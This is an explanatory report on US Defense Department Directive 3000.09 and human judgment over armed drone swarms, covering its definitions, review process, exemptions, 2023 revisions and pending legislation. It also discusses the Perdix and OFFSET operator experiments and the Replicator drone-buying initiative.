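# US Department of Defense rules on human judgment over drone swarms

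## What Directive 3000.09 requires

A drone swarm is a group of drones or ground robots that coordinate with one another and take their orders as a group. One person cannot steer a hundred armed drones individually, or watch a hundred video feeds, so a military that wants to use such a swarm needs a rule about what that person has to decide. In the United States the main rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the revision that replaced it in January 2023. (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025; according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this is a secondary designation.)

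The directive is internal policy rather than a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained in a letter to the armed services committees. It binds the military services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department, and it covers a weapon from design and purchase to use in battle. It sets standards for design, testing and training, and requires an extra approval by top officials for certain autonomous weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each strike.

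### How the directive classifies weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes weapon systems by who or what selects the particular target.

A semi-autonomous weapon system should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". For instance, the gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile locks the seeker on to one tank and fires, and the missile then steers itself to the target. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the munition in, as long as the operator decides what to hit.

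Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A common example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives on it. Its crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but the munition selects the particular radar.

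An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also selects its own targets, but its operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. For example, Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that defends US warships against incoming missiles, fires by itself in automatic mode while a sailor watches and can halt it. None of these definitions depends on artificial intelligence. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports a defence official's statement that not all future autonomous weapons would use it.

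Whether a swarm is working as a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon depends largely on whether an operator has selected a "specific target group". The directive uses this phrase to mean a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, and not "a general class of targets or a specific type of target". If a commander orders forty drones to destroy the tank company parked in a certain wood, and the drones divide the tanks among themselves, the swarm is working as a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator selected the group, even though nobody assigned each drone a tank. If the order is instead to destroy any tank of a certain model within ten kilometres of the wood, the same drones, perhaps with the same software, are working as an autonomous weapon. The department treats a system built for both kinds of order as autonomous when deciding whether it needs the extra approval.

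The distinction is fairly clear as written but can be hard to apply to a particular product. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that the military is pushing AI into its weapons while people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

### What gives "human judgment" its content

The directive's central sentence requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Strictly, this is a design requirement. A separate paragraph on conduct says that anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The glossary does not define "appropriate levels", an omission that officials defend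 as flexibility and critics call a loophole.

Most of the practical requirements therefore come from the duties around that sentence. The services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which is a serious concern when many machines interact. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get new input from the operator before continuing.

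Each service must also train operators and commanders in what the system can and cannot do, including under enemy interference, and certify that the operators have been trained. The interface should be easy for a trained operator to understand. It must show the system's status, make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

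The requirement on time and area is the closest the directive comes to limiting what a commander may delegate to a swarm, because it holds the drones to bounds that a person set beforehand. But the directive sets no maximum duration, area or number of drones per operator. A six-hour hunt across a whole district meets this standard as fully as a ten-minute attack on a single road, provided the drones stay within the time and area the commander intended. If the larger mission were reckless, other rules, above all the law of war, would have to prohibit it.

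The directive requires the department to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. According to the glossary, this means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Weapons that use AI must also comply with the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

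Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than this. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, a Defense Department official cites the directive to support the claim that the military has always kept a human operator "in the loop" when it uses autonomous systems. The 2023 text does not require this, and it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can operate without a human "in the loop", in the ordinary sense of that phrase.

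### Senior review

The extra approval, called senior review, comes in two rounds. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that its design and planned use account for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Formal development starts after the preliminary design review or, in the largest programmes, at a decision point called Milestone B, so research and early prototypes come before the first round of senior review.

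The second round of approval comes before fielding. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary, and the other two officials approve again. They must verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that the interface, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed people to exercise judgment, and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. They also need a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings. "Fielding" means putting a weapon into operational use through any purchasing route, including rapid prototyping, but it excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

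A new version of an approved weapon must go through both rounds of review again if it falls outside the earlier approval because its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or the enemy countermeasures it faces, are substantially different. Swarm software may change every few weeks, so how often swarms need a new review depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially". A working group drawn from across the department advises the services on whether a weapon needs review.

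Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

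The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only weapons that target materiel (equipment). A base-defence gun built to select people as targets would need senior review. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still meet the standards on judgment, testing and training. The department's purchasing rules must also require officials to document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, before development and again before fielding.

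If a weapon does not qualify for an exemption, any official involved in the review may still ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need".

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict these requirements are in practice. In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

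### What lies outside the directive

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually (by laser or wire, for example), mines or unexploded ordnance. It also excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and systems that are not weapon systems.

The last two exclusions affect swarms. A swarm of unarmed drones can search a town, identify vehicles and pass their positions to an artillery battery without any of the drones falling under the directive. Software that recommends targets to a headquarters can also fall outside it if the department does not class the software as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, would close this gap by treating the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

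### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Many accounts still quote the directive's 2012 wording, which has since been rewritten. Under its own terms, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) would lapse in November 2022 unless the department reissued it, cancelled it or certified it as current within five years. Some leaders in the department had come to treat it as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to building autonomous weapons, according to Lawfare, a national security law publication. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said one aim of the rewrite was clarity.

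The 2023 revision kept the two-stage review and, almost word for word, the sentence about human judgment. It added a geographic limit to the existing time limit, as well as the AI principles, the working group and the rule on reviewing modified weapons again. It also dropped the word "human" in several places, so that "human-supervised" weapons became "operator-supervised" ones. This changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

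Other edits in 2023 loosened the department's requirements. Testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as intended, where the 2012 version required them to "ensure" it. The exemption for weapons that defend crewed platforms and installations now also covers weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived, but the 2023 waiver clause has no such exception. This may have little practical effect, because a separate paragraph, which the waiver clause does not mention, also requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

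The new version of the directive omits a 2012 rule that matters especially for swarms. Under that rule, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost communications must not start selecting targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. The definitions partly cover this case, because a drone meant to choose its own targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode and so loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. But the 2012 rule explicitly prohibited designing semi-autonomous drones to do this when jamming cut the link, whereas the new version allows such a drone to be considered for approval.

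### Notices to Congress

Congress has so far required the department to report on the directive but has not changed its substance. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

*Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the U.S. Congress' act for fiscal 2026, requires the secretary to report each waiver to the committees within 30 days. The report must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports due under the 2025 act. The waiver notices must be unclassified, though they may have a classified annex, and the section does not require anyone to publish them.

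### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11*, which gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year. CSIS described this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle, though the 2012 version had its own five-year deadline.

The memorandum gives only general guidance on what the update should contain. The new text must provide for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must fit a wider policy that calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for AI that is reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so it gives the secretary no instruction to keep or drop that standard. Horowitz told NOTUS that possible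 changes did not greatly worry him, because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

No updated directive had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though an unreleased revision could exist. The January 2023 text remains the latest known public version. Meanwhile, a Pentagon memo of 30 November schedules the creation of a four-star headquarters for unmanned forces, with initial operations by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent's article does not mention a new version of the directive.

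### The Senate bill

Congress may settle part of the question. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, traced most of the language to a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into the committee's text. Parts of the language come from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

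The draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would keep the directive's central phrase but require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", whereas the directive requires only a design that allows them to. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also forbid using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would ban outright any decision by such technology to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

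Liang listed the features that each system would need: supervision by human operators, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that enables manual control, monitoring data for the controllers, and records of how the system selected its targets. Read literally, these requirements go well beyond the directive, under which an autonomous weapon without a supervisor can pass senior review. They could be a problem for a swarm that has to keep fighting after jamming cuts its radio links. But they mostly concern equipment and records. NOTUS noted that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like, and a commander could not learn from it which decisions about a swarm must stay with a person.

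The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons perform as expected. The department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the testing standard could become law when few people are left to apply it.

The House Armed Services Committee's version is less detailed; it requires the Pentagon to update its policy but leaves most of the specifics to the department. It goes further than the directive in one respect. Under an amendment described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, the policy would have to cover AI that helps with planning, target development or engagement recommendations.

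The Senate bill, S. 4784, stalled over the summer. On 14 July a vote to end debate on whether to take it up failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, and LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) lists a further motion to proceed on 27 July. The bill had probably not become law by the end of November. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the memo that Vincent obtained still treats legislation for such a command as uncertain.

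## Perdix and OFFSET: tests of one person commanding many drones

Under Directive 3000.09, a commander may set the bounds of a swarm's attack and let the drones operate within them. This assumes that one person can direct a large swarm. The Department of Defense tested that assumption with real machines in two efforts, Perdix and OFFSET, between 2014 and 2021. Both relied on mission-level control, in which a person sets the swarm's task, area and limits without approving each action. No account of either effort mentions a live weapon.

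### Perdix

A Perdix drone weighs 290 grams, fits in the palm of a hand and can fly for more than 20 minutes. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed it, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory began adapting it for military use in 2013. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which Ashton Carter created in 2012 to develop new military technology, then tested it repeatedly. Air Force pilots first dropped the drones from F-16 jets in 2014, and a year later the office flew a swarm of 20 in Alaska, according to AIN's *Pentagon Demonstrates 'Swarming' of Micro Drones*.

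The best-known test took place in October 2016 at China Lake, a naval weapons station in California. Three F/A-18 jets flying at about six-tenths of the speed of sound released 103 drones from their flare dispensers. The drones had to survive the ejection and then form a group. The department announced the test on 9 January 2017, the day after CBS showed it on *60 Minutes*.

The swarm had no leader, so the other drones could adjust when one dropped out or a new one joined. Each drone radioed its position and current task to the others, many times a second while they were first dividing up a job. In the announcement by the Department of Defense (2017), William Roper, the office's director, called this "one distributed brain".

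Operators gave the swarm general instructions. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, they called "plays", as a sports coach does, and the drones worked out how to run them. One play was to survey a field. Roper described another in CBS News' *Preview*: "as a team go fly down the road". The department's video of the test shows the drones flying in a line, a horseshoe and a circle, as Defense Daily's *DoD Office Launches Swarm Of 103 Micro UAVs* reported. The drones could not change the play, which in the office's view made the swarm predictable. An operator could therefore know that the swarm would survey a field, but not which drone would fly where.

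Roper also stressed that humans would "always be in the loop" in the department's future battle networks. The phrase fits Perdix only loosely, because at China Lake a person chose the play but nobody approved each drone's movements. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a stronger promise in 60 Minutes' *Military Drones*. He took the directive's words about human judgment to mean that only humans would make life-or-death decisions, although that is not in the directive.

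The China Lake test showed that a hundred cheap drones could survive a launch from fighter jets and coordinate without a leader. It revealed little about the operators, because the department published no measurements of how well they followed what the swarm was doing. The announcement also does not mention any opponent trying to jam the drones' radios.

### OFFSET's field experiments

OFFSET, short for OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics, paid much more attention to the operator than Perdix did. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started it in 2017 to let small infantry units use swarms of up to about 250 air and ground robots in cities. *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) quotes the programme manager, Timothy Chung, as saying he did not want 100 to 250 soldiers or marines "running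 around with joysticks in their hands".

Teams led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each built a complete swarm from small, mostly commercial robots. They tested the swarms in six field experiments, first at a New York fire department training site and then at military training grounds across the country. The swarms grew over time. Raytheon's team used up to 55 aerial and 30 ground robots in the third experiment, and up to 139 aerial and 44 ground robots in the last.

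That last experiment took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. The robots had to map the town and find a "high-value target" while avoiding simulated enemies. Beforehand, Janes reported that both teams would try to have one operator control more than 200 drones. Neither team is reported to have done so. Northrop's operator controlled 174 robots, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, according to Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that Raytheon's operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) gives a total of more than 300, but that combines the two teams' swarms. Taranta and colleagues write that logistics,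 not technology, kept their own swarm from reaching 250 in an official experiment.

The "single operator" also had a good deal of help. Northrop's team settled on five roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and the plan, and a swarm operator turned the plan into orders for the robots. A health engineer watched the network and diagnosed faults, while a field operations officer and support staff launched, recovered and repaired the machines. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures. The split between commander and operator, which left the commander unable to redirect the swarm directly, may last longer. This matters because the directive expects both to be able to exercise judgment.

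### From an order to a robot's movements

Raytheon's swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked over a three-dimensional model of the town, without a direct view of the robots. A menu offered ready-made "tactics", such as surveying a building, cordoning off an area or exploring indoors. An order to survey the outside of a building went through these steps:

1. The commander pointed a hand controller at the building in the model and chose "Surveil". The commander could name particular robots or a labelled group, or leave the choice to the software.
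2. If the commander left it open, a central program called the dispatcher picked suitable drones close to the building. It needed a set number with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.
3. Each drone planned its own route, climbed above the rooftops, flew across and came down to scan its part of the building. A drone with a blocked path first tried to solve the problem itself. If it stayed stuck, the commander could order a "Nudge", which moved it up a little before it planned again.
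4. When a drone recognised something of interest, it reported the find over a mobile network and an icon appeared in the model. An enemy's icon came with a ring that marked how far its simulated attack could reach.
5. A fresh drone could take over when a battery ran low, and each drone flew back to the launch area when its task was done.

The team also combined many tactics into a mission plan before each exercise. The commander then released the plan in stages, usually a search of the whole town, then a closer search for the target and an attempt to secure it. Starting a plan took little effort, but the interface had no real way to amend one as new intelligence came in, so the commanders issued separate tactics themselves.

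Northrop's operator drew gestures on a screen, but the underlying software had a similar structure. The software built tactics from "primitives", which are behaviours of a single robot, and primitives used algorithms to read sensors and drive motors. For example, to carry out an "overhead scan", the software divided an area into regions and sent drones to them with a "move-to" primitive, which used algorithms for navigation and obstacle avoidance.

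Ready-made tactics raise the number of robots that one person can handle, and a measure called fan-out shows why. If NT is the time a robot can work acceptably without attention and IT is the time it takes to give it instructions, then

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT.

If each robot needs 5 seconds of instruction and can then work alone for 55 seconds, one operator can manage 12 robots, a number called the fan-out. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier research in which operators managed eight to twelve robots at once. One order that sends out thirty drones cuts the instruction time per drone to a fraction of a second, which raises the fan-out.

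### How heavily the swarm loaded its commander

Fan-out is a calculation, and the best direct evidence on whether one person can supervise a swarm comes from Raytheon's team at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* All three belonged to organisations that had helped build the system.

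Researchers studied two commanders over twelve shifts. Eight shifts took place in the mock town and four in a hotel conference room, with only simulated robots, because of rain. Both commanders were developers of the system who had worked on the project since 2017, used the interface for several hours a week and considered themselves good at video games.

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking effort. The researchers combined these estimates with one of visual effort to produce an overall score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

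Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 were in the overload range, or about 3.1 percent (the paper gives 3.2), and none were in the underload range. The average was about 47. On these figures, commanding the swarm was demanding but manageable.

Workload sometimes rose well above the average, however, and eight of the twelve shifts included at least some overload. On 16 November, when the team launched as many robots as it could in front of visitors, 16 percent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. Later in that shift, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to work out which robots were still active. The longest spell, four and a quarter minutes, came the next day, when the network kept failing. Overload thus tended to occur when the commander had lost track of the swarm or had to sort out its problems, and in combat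 those would be bad times to have to make decisions about force.

The commanders' comments support this reading. One recalled that the team kept giving orders while the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute out of date, and said, "We were flying blind." The same commander felt overloaded when the software could not be trusted to choose robots and each one had to be picked by hand. Once, a wrong choice could have launched a real drone instead of a simulated one near the safety crew.

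The 3 percent figure is also less precise than it looks. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average from an earlier model for visual effort, which was probably a large part of the job. They had built that model and trained the neural networks for a laboratory task in which one person supervised one simulated aircraft. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with random values based on the good ones. Stress seems to have made the estimates of physical effort too high. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

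The study had only two participants, both experts, so it cannot show how an ordinary soldier would cope. Even their results differed. One commander had 263 of the 377 overload readings despite working fewer of the measured shifts, though that commander also worked during the visitors' day and the worst network failures. DARPA planned to have a trained soldier command the swarm at an Army exercise in early 2022, which would have been a fairer test.

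No single commander had 100 physical robots in action at once during any of the measured shifts, despite the "100 robots" in the paper's title. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes, and the count passed 100 only after the team added simulated ones. Raytheon's largest swarm in the study had 140 physical robots in the launch area and two commanders, who divided the ground between them.

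### Newer studies of operators

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller and easier situations than those at Fort Campbell, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result there. The researchers recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their effort from 1 to 7. When the swarm shrank slightly from one clip to the next, viewers' effort ratings tended to stay high. Small increases felt no harder than a constant size, and sometimes easier. When the swarm grew by eight drones at once, accuracy fell.

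This suggests that the effort of watching a swarm depends on both its size and how that size has been changing. The finding is relevant to Fort Campbell, where robots constantly dropped out and returned. But Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of the monitoring, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The clips did not test that work.

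In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), three operators with tablets supervised eight robots for ten minutes in a 16-by-14-metre model factory. The robots completed eight tasks made up of 33 smaller ones. There were fewer than three robots per person, so the trial has little bearing on whether one person can command a hundred.

### What stood in for weapons

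At Fort Campbell, printed square codes represented enemies, civilians, bombs and the high-value target. A robot read each code with its camera and looked up its meaning. To "neutralise" an enemy, a robot with the right notional equipment had to come close enough to exchange a Bluetooth signal with it, and some targets required several robots at once. Enemies could neutralise robots in the same way.

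The codes let the teams concentrate on building large swarms, but they also removed the hardest part of a decision to use force. A commander never had to judge whether a figure in a doorway was a fighter or a resident, because the code showed which. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition might add to the commander's workload. Live video might help a commander check a target. The team had tried it in earlier experiments, but the pictures were poor, the network had little spare capacity, and robots inside buildings lost contact.

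The experiments therefore help show whether a person can direct a swarm, but not whether that person can judge its use of force. The directive did not require them to test that judgment, since it does not cover unarmed platforms. Whether directing a swarm counts as controlling its attacks is a separate dispute.

Adding weapons would raise that question at once. An Army armaments specialist who watched the final experiment told Steinquest that the task now was to find ways to "generate lethality" with the technology. Taranta and colleagues describe a possible primitive that would recognise an inescapable danger, interrupt the robot's movement and "engage the threat". An armed robot with such a primitive could use force while carrying out an order only to move from one place to another.

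Having the commander approve each engagement would bring back the problem that ready-made tactics were meant to solve. A hundred decisions at 30 seconds each would take 50 minutes, and the batteries in Raytheon's drones lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

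## Replicator and its successors: buying drones in large numbers

In August 2023, after the Perdix and OFFSET experiments, the Department of Defense set out to buy thousands of drones, some of them armed. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who had approved the revised directive that January, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August and gave details in a second speech on 6 September. The department's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) gives the goal as fielding "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, such as air, sea and land, within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

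Replicator was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. In the August speech, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Hicks described China's biggest advantage as mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." The United States would respond with "attritable" systems, meaning ones cheap enough that a commander can accept losing them. Because China's advantage included people, drones that each needed a pilot would have done little to offset it. Replicator made most sense if a few operators could handle many machines, and OFFSET had shown this only with unarmed robots and expert commanders.

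### What officials said about human control

In the September speech, Hicks called the department's policy on autonomy in weapons "clear" and said that a human is always responsible for the use of force, The Hill reported in *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense*. This is consistent with Directive 3000.09, but a commander can be responsible for a strike without having approved it or known which vehicle the drone would hit. The directive allows that if the weapon meets the directive's standards and stays within the limits the commander intended.

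Hicks was less clear about how much of Replicator concerned weapons. The official term was "all-domain attritable autonomy", or ADA2, and she said that ADA2 systems and weapons were "not synonymous" because such systems had many other uses. The *ADA2 Killer Robots Letter*, from the US advocacy group Public Citizen, replied that this was "no place for strategic ambiguity". It called autonomous weapons unethical even if a human is "ultimately" responsible for them, and said that swarms carry a heightened risk because networked autonomous systems are hard to predict.

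In a November 2023 Associated Press article, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that officials still insisted humans would always be in control. Experts, however, predicted that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably push people into supervisory roles. Bajak thought this especially likely with swarms.

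The two positions may differ less than they appear. A supervisor who can stop an engagement has some control over it, and the directive permits weapons with such a supervisor. It also permits autonomous weapons without one, which are harder to reconcile with the officials' assurance. Bajak found little dispute, even among Pentagon officials, that the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons within a few years. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was then formally assessing any.

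### How the department chose and paid for the drones

*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), the fullest public history of Replicator, puts the cost at about $1 billion, split roughly equally between fiscal 2024 and 2025. Hicks and Sherman both have a stake in Replicator's reputation. Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter and named the initiative.

At first the department paid for Replicator out of existing programmes and accounts that were underspent. Congress publicly acknowledged "more than $200,000,000" for fiscal 2024, but the real total was higher. Congress and the department had agreed not to identify the budget lines, because doing so would have shown which kinds of drone the department was buying first.

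The military services nominated systems, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, coordinated the work. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023 and the second in summer 2024. To save time, officials ran steps in parallel. A regional command, the Joint Staff and a service normally confirm a military need one after another, over weeks, but for Replicator they could do it together on one secure call.

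Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led the group that oversaw this work. Under the directive, Grady was also one of the officials who had to approve an autonomous weapon in senior review, and Hicks, as deputy secretary, could waive that review. The people pressing for speed therefore also held much of the power to slow the work down. That could have made any reviews quicker and better informed, or less independent. Hicks and Sherman describe the funding and secrecy in detail, but they do not describe a senior review of any weapon.

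### Which systems were armed

At least one of the purchases was a weapon, the Switchblade 600. In a speech quoted in Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*, Hicks named it as part of the first batch. Like Israel's Harpy, it is a loitering munition, which circles until it has a target and then dives.

That description does not settle how the directive classifies it. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon, but a Switchblade is semi-autonomous if its operator picks the target from the munition's video. In that case it needs no senior review, as long as it has no autonomous mode. An update that let the munition pick its own target would change its class. The department has declined to discuss the review of particular weapons, so outsiders have to infer a weapon's class from how it works.

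The second batch included low-cost long-range strike systems and small drones for infantry companies. By November 2024 the department had given contracts to more than 30 hardware and software companies, with over 50 subcontractors, but had publicly named only a fraction of them, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the drones carried weapons.

### Software for mixed fleets

Drones from so many manufacturers do not work together by default. The second batch therefore emphasized software for communications that hold up under attack, for command and control, and for what Hicks and Sherman call "collaborative autonomy" among different kinds of machine. Hicks required whoever nominated a new drone to find the money for it, but she exempted this software. The exemption suggests that leaders considered the software essential and doubted that any one service would pay for something all the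 services needed.

The software also makes the directive harder to apply. Each OFFSET team built its whole swarm and could test it as one system. In a mixed fleet, one company may supply the drone, another the radio link and a third the program that assigns tasks. The directive requires the services to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which could arise here when products that each worked properly in their own tests are combined. A drone that strikes only targets chosen by its operator could also become part of an autonomous weapon if the shared software started choosing targets for it. Opinions differ on whether the department should class such software as a weapon in its own right.

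### What arrived by August 2025

In a London speech in December 2024, Hicks still gave August 2025 as the target date (Department of Defense, 2024). Hicks and Sherman write that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. The best public figure for deliveries comes from a former military official at the Defense Innovation Unit, whom they quote. The official said that by June 2025 "hundreds" of systems had reached the forces and thousands more were on contract.

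"Multiple thousands" must mean at least two thousand, so with about two months left the department had apparently delivered less than half of its minimum target. Production was continuing, and deliveries could have risen quickly. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether the department met the goal by the deadline, and that it may have met it since. In December 2025 the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, for whom the drones were mainly intended, said Replicator was "very much alive" and that forces were exercising with it, but gave no number.

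In a second phase, Replicator 2, the department bought defences against small drones, mainly to protect bases. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved its resources to a new task force, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. These defences are less likely than attack drones to need senior review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that protect bases and target only equipment.

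### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

When the two years ended, the original Replicator effort moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division of Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal reported the move in September 2025 and gave delays as one reason.

By then Congress had provided much more money for this kind of drone. A budget act signed on 4 July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems. From their own reading of the budget lines, Hicks and Sherman estimate that the act as a whole put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding what Replicator had started. They do not expect the department or Congress to confirm this estimate.

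In 2026 the group held a prize contest for orchestration software, which turns a commander's instructions into tasks for many unmanned systems at once. The software was to take orders in plain language. This is a significant change from OFFSET, where Raytheon's commander picked from a menu of tactics that the developers had defined in advance.

Ordinary language is quicker to use but easier to misread, and small differences in wording matter under the directive. "Destroy the tanks in the wood" might mean the tank company the commander has just seen there, which is a specific target group. It might also mean any tank that turns up in the wood during the next hour, which is a type of target within an area. If the software acted on the second meaning when the commander intended the first, a semi-autonomous attack would become an autonomous one.

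One remedy would be for the software to show its interpretation and wait for the commander to confirm it, much as soldiers repeat orders back over the radio. The directive does not specifically require this, but it requires an interface that trained operators can easily understand.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an artificial intelligence strategy (Department of War, 2026) that set up seven leading projects. One, Swarm Forge, is a competition that pairs elite military units with technology developers to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy required each project's intended users to give a first demonstration of it within six months.

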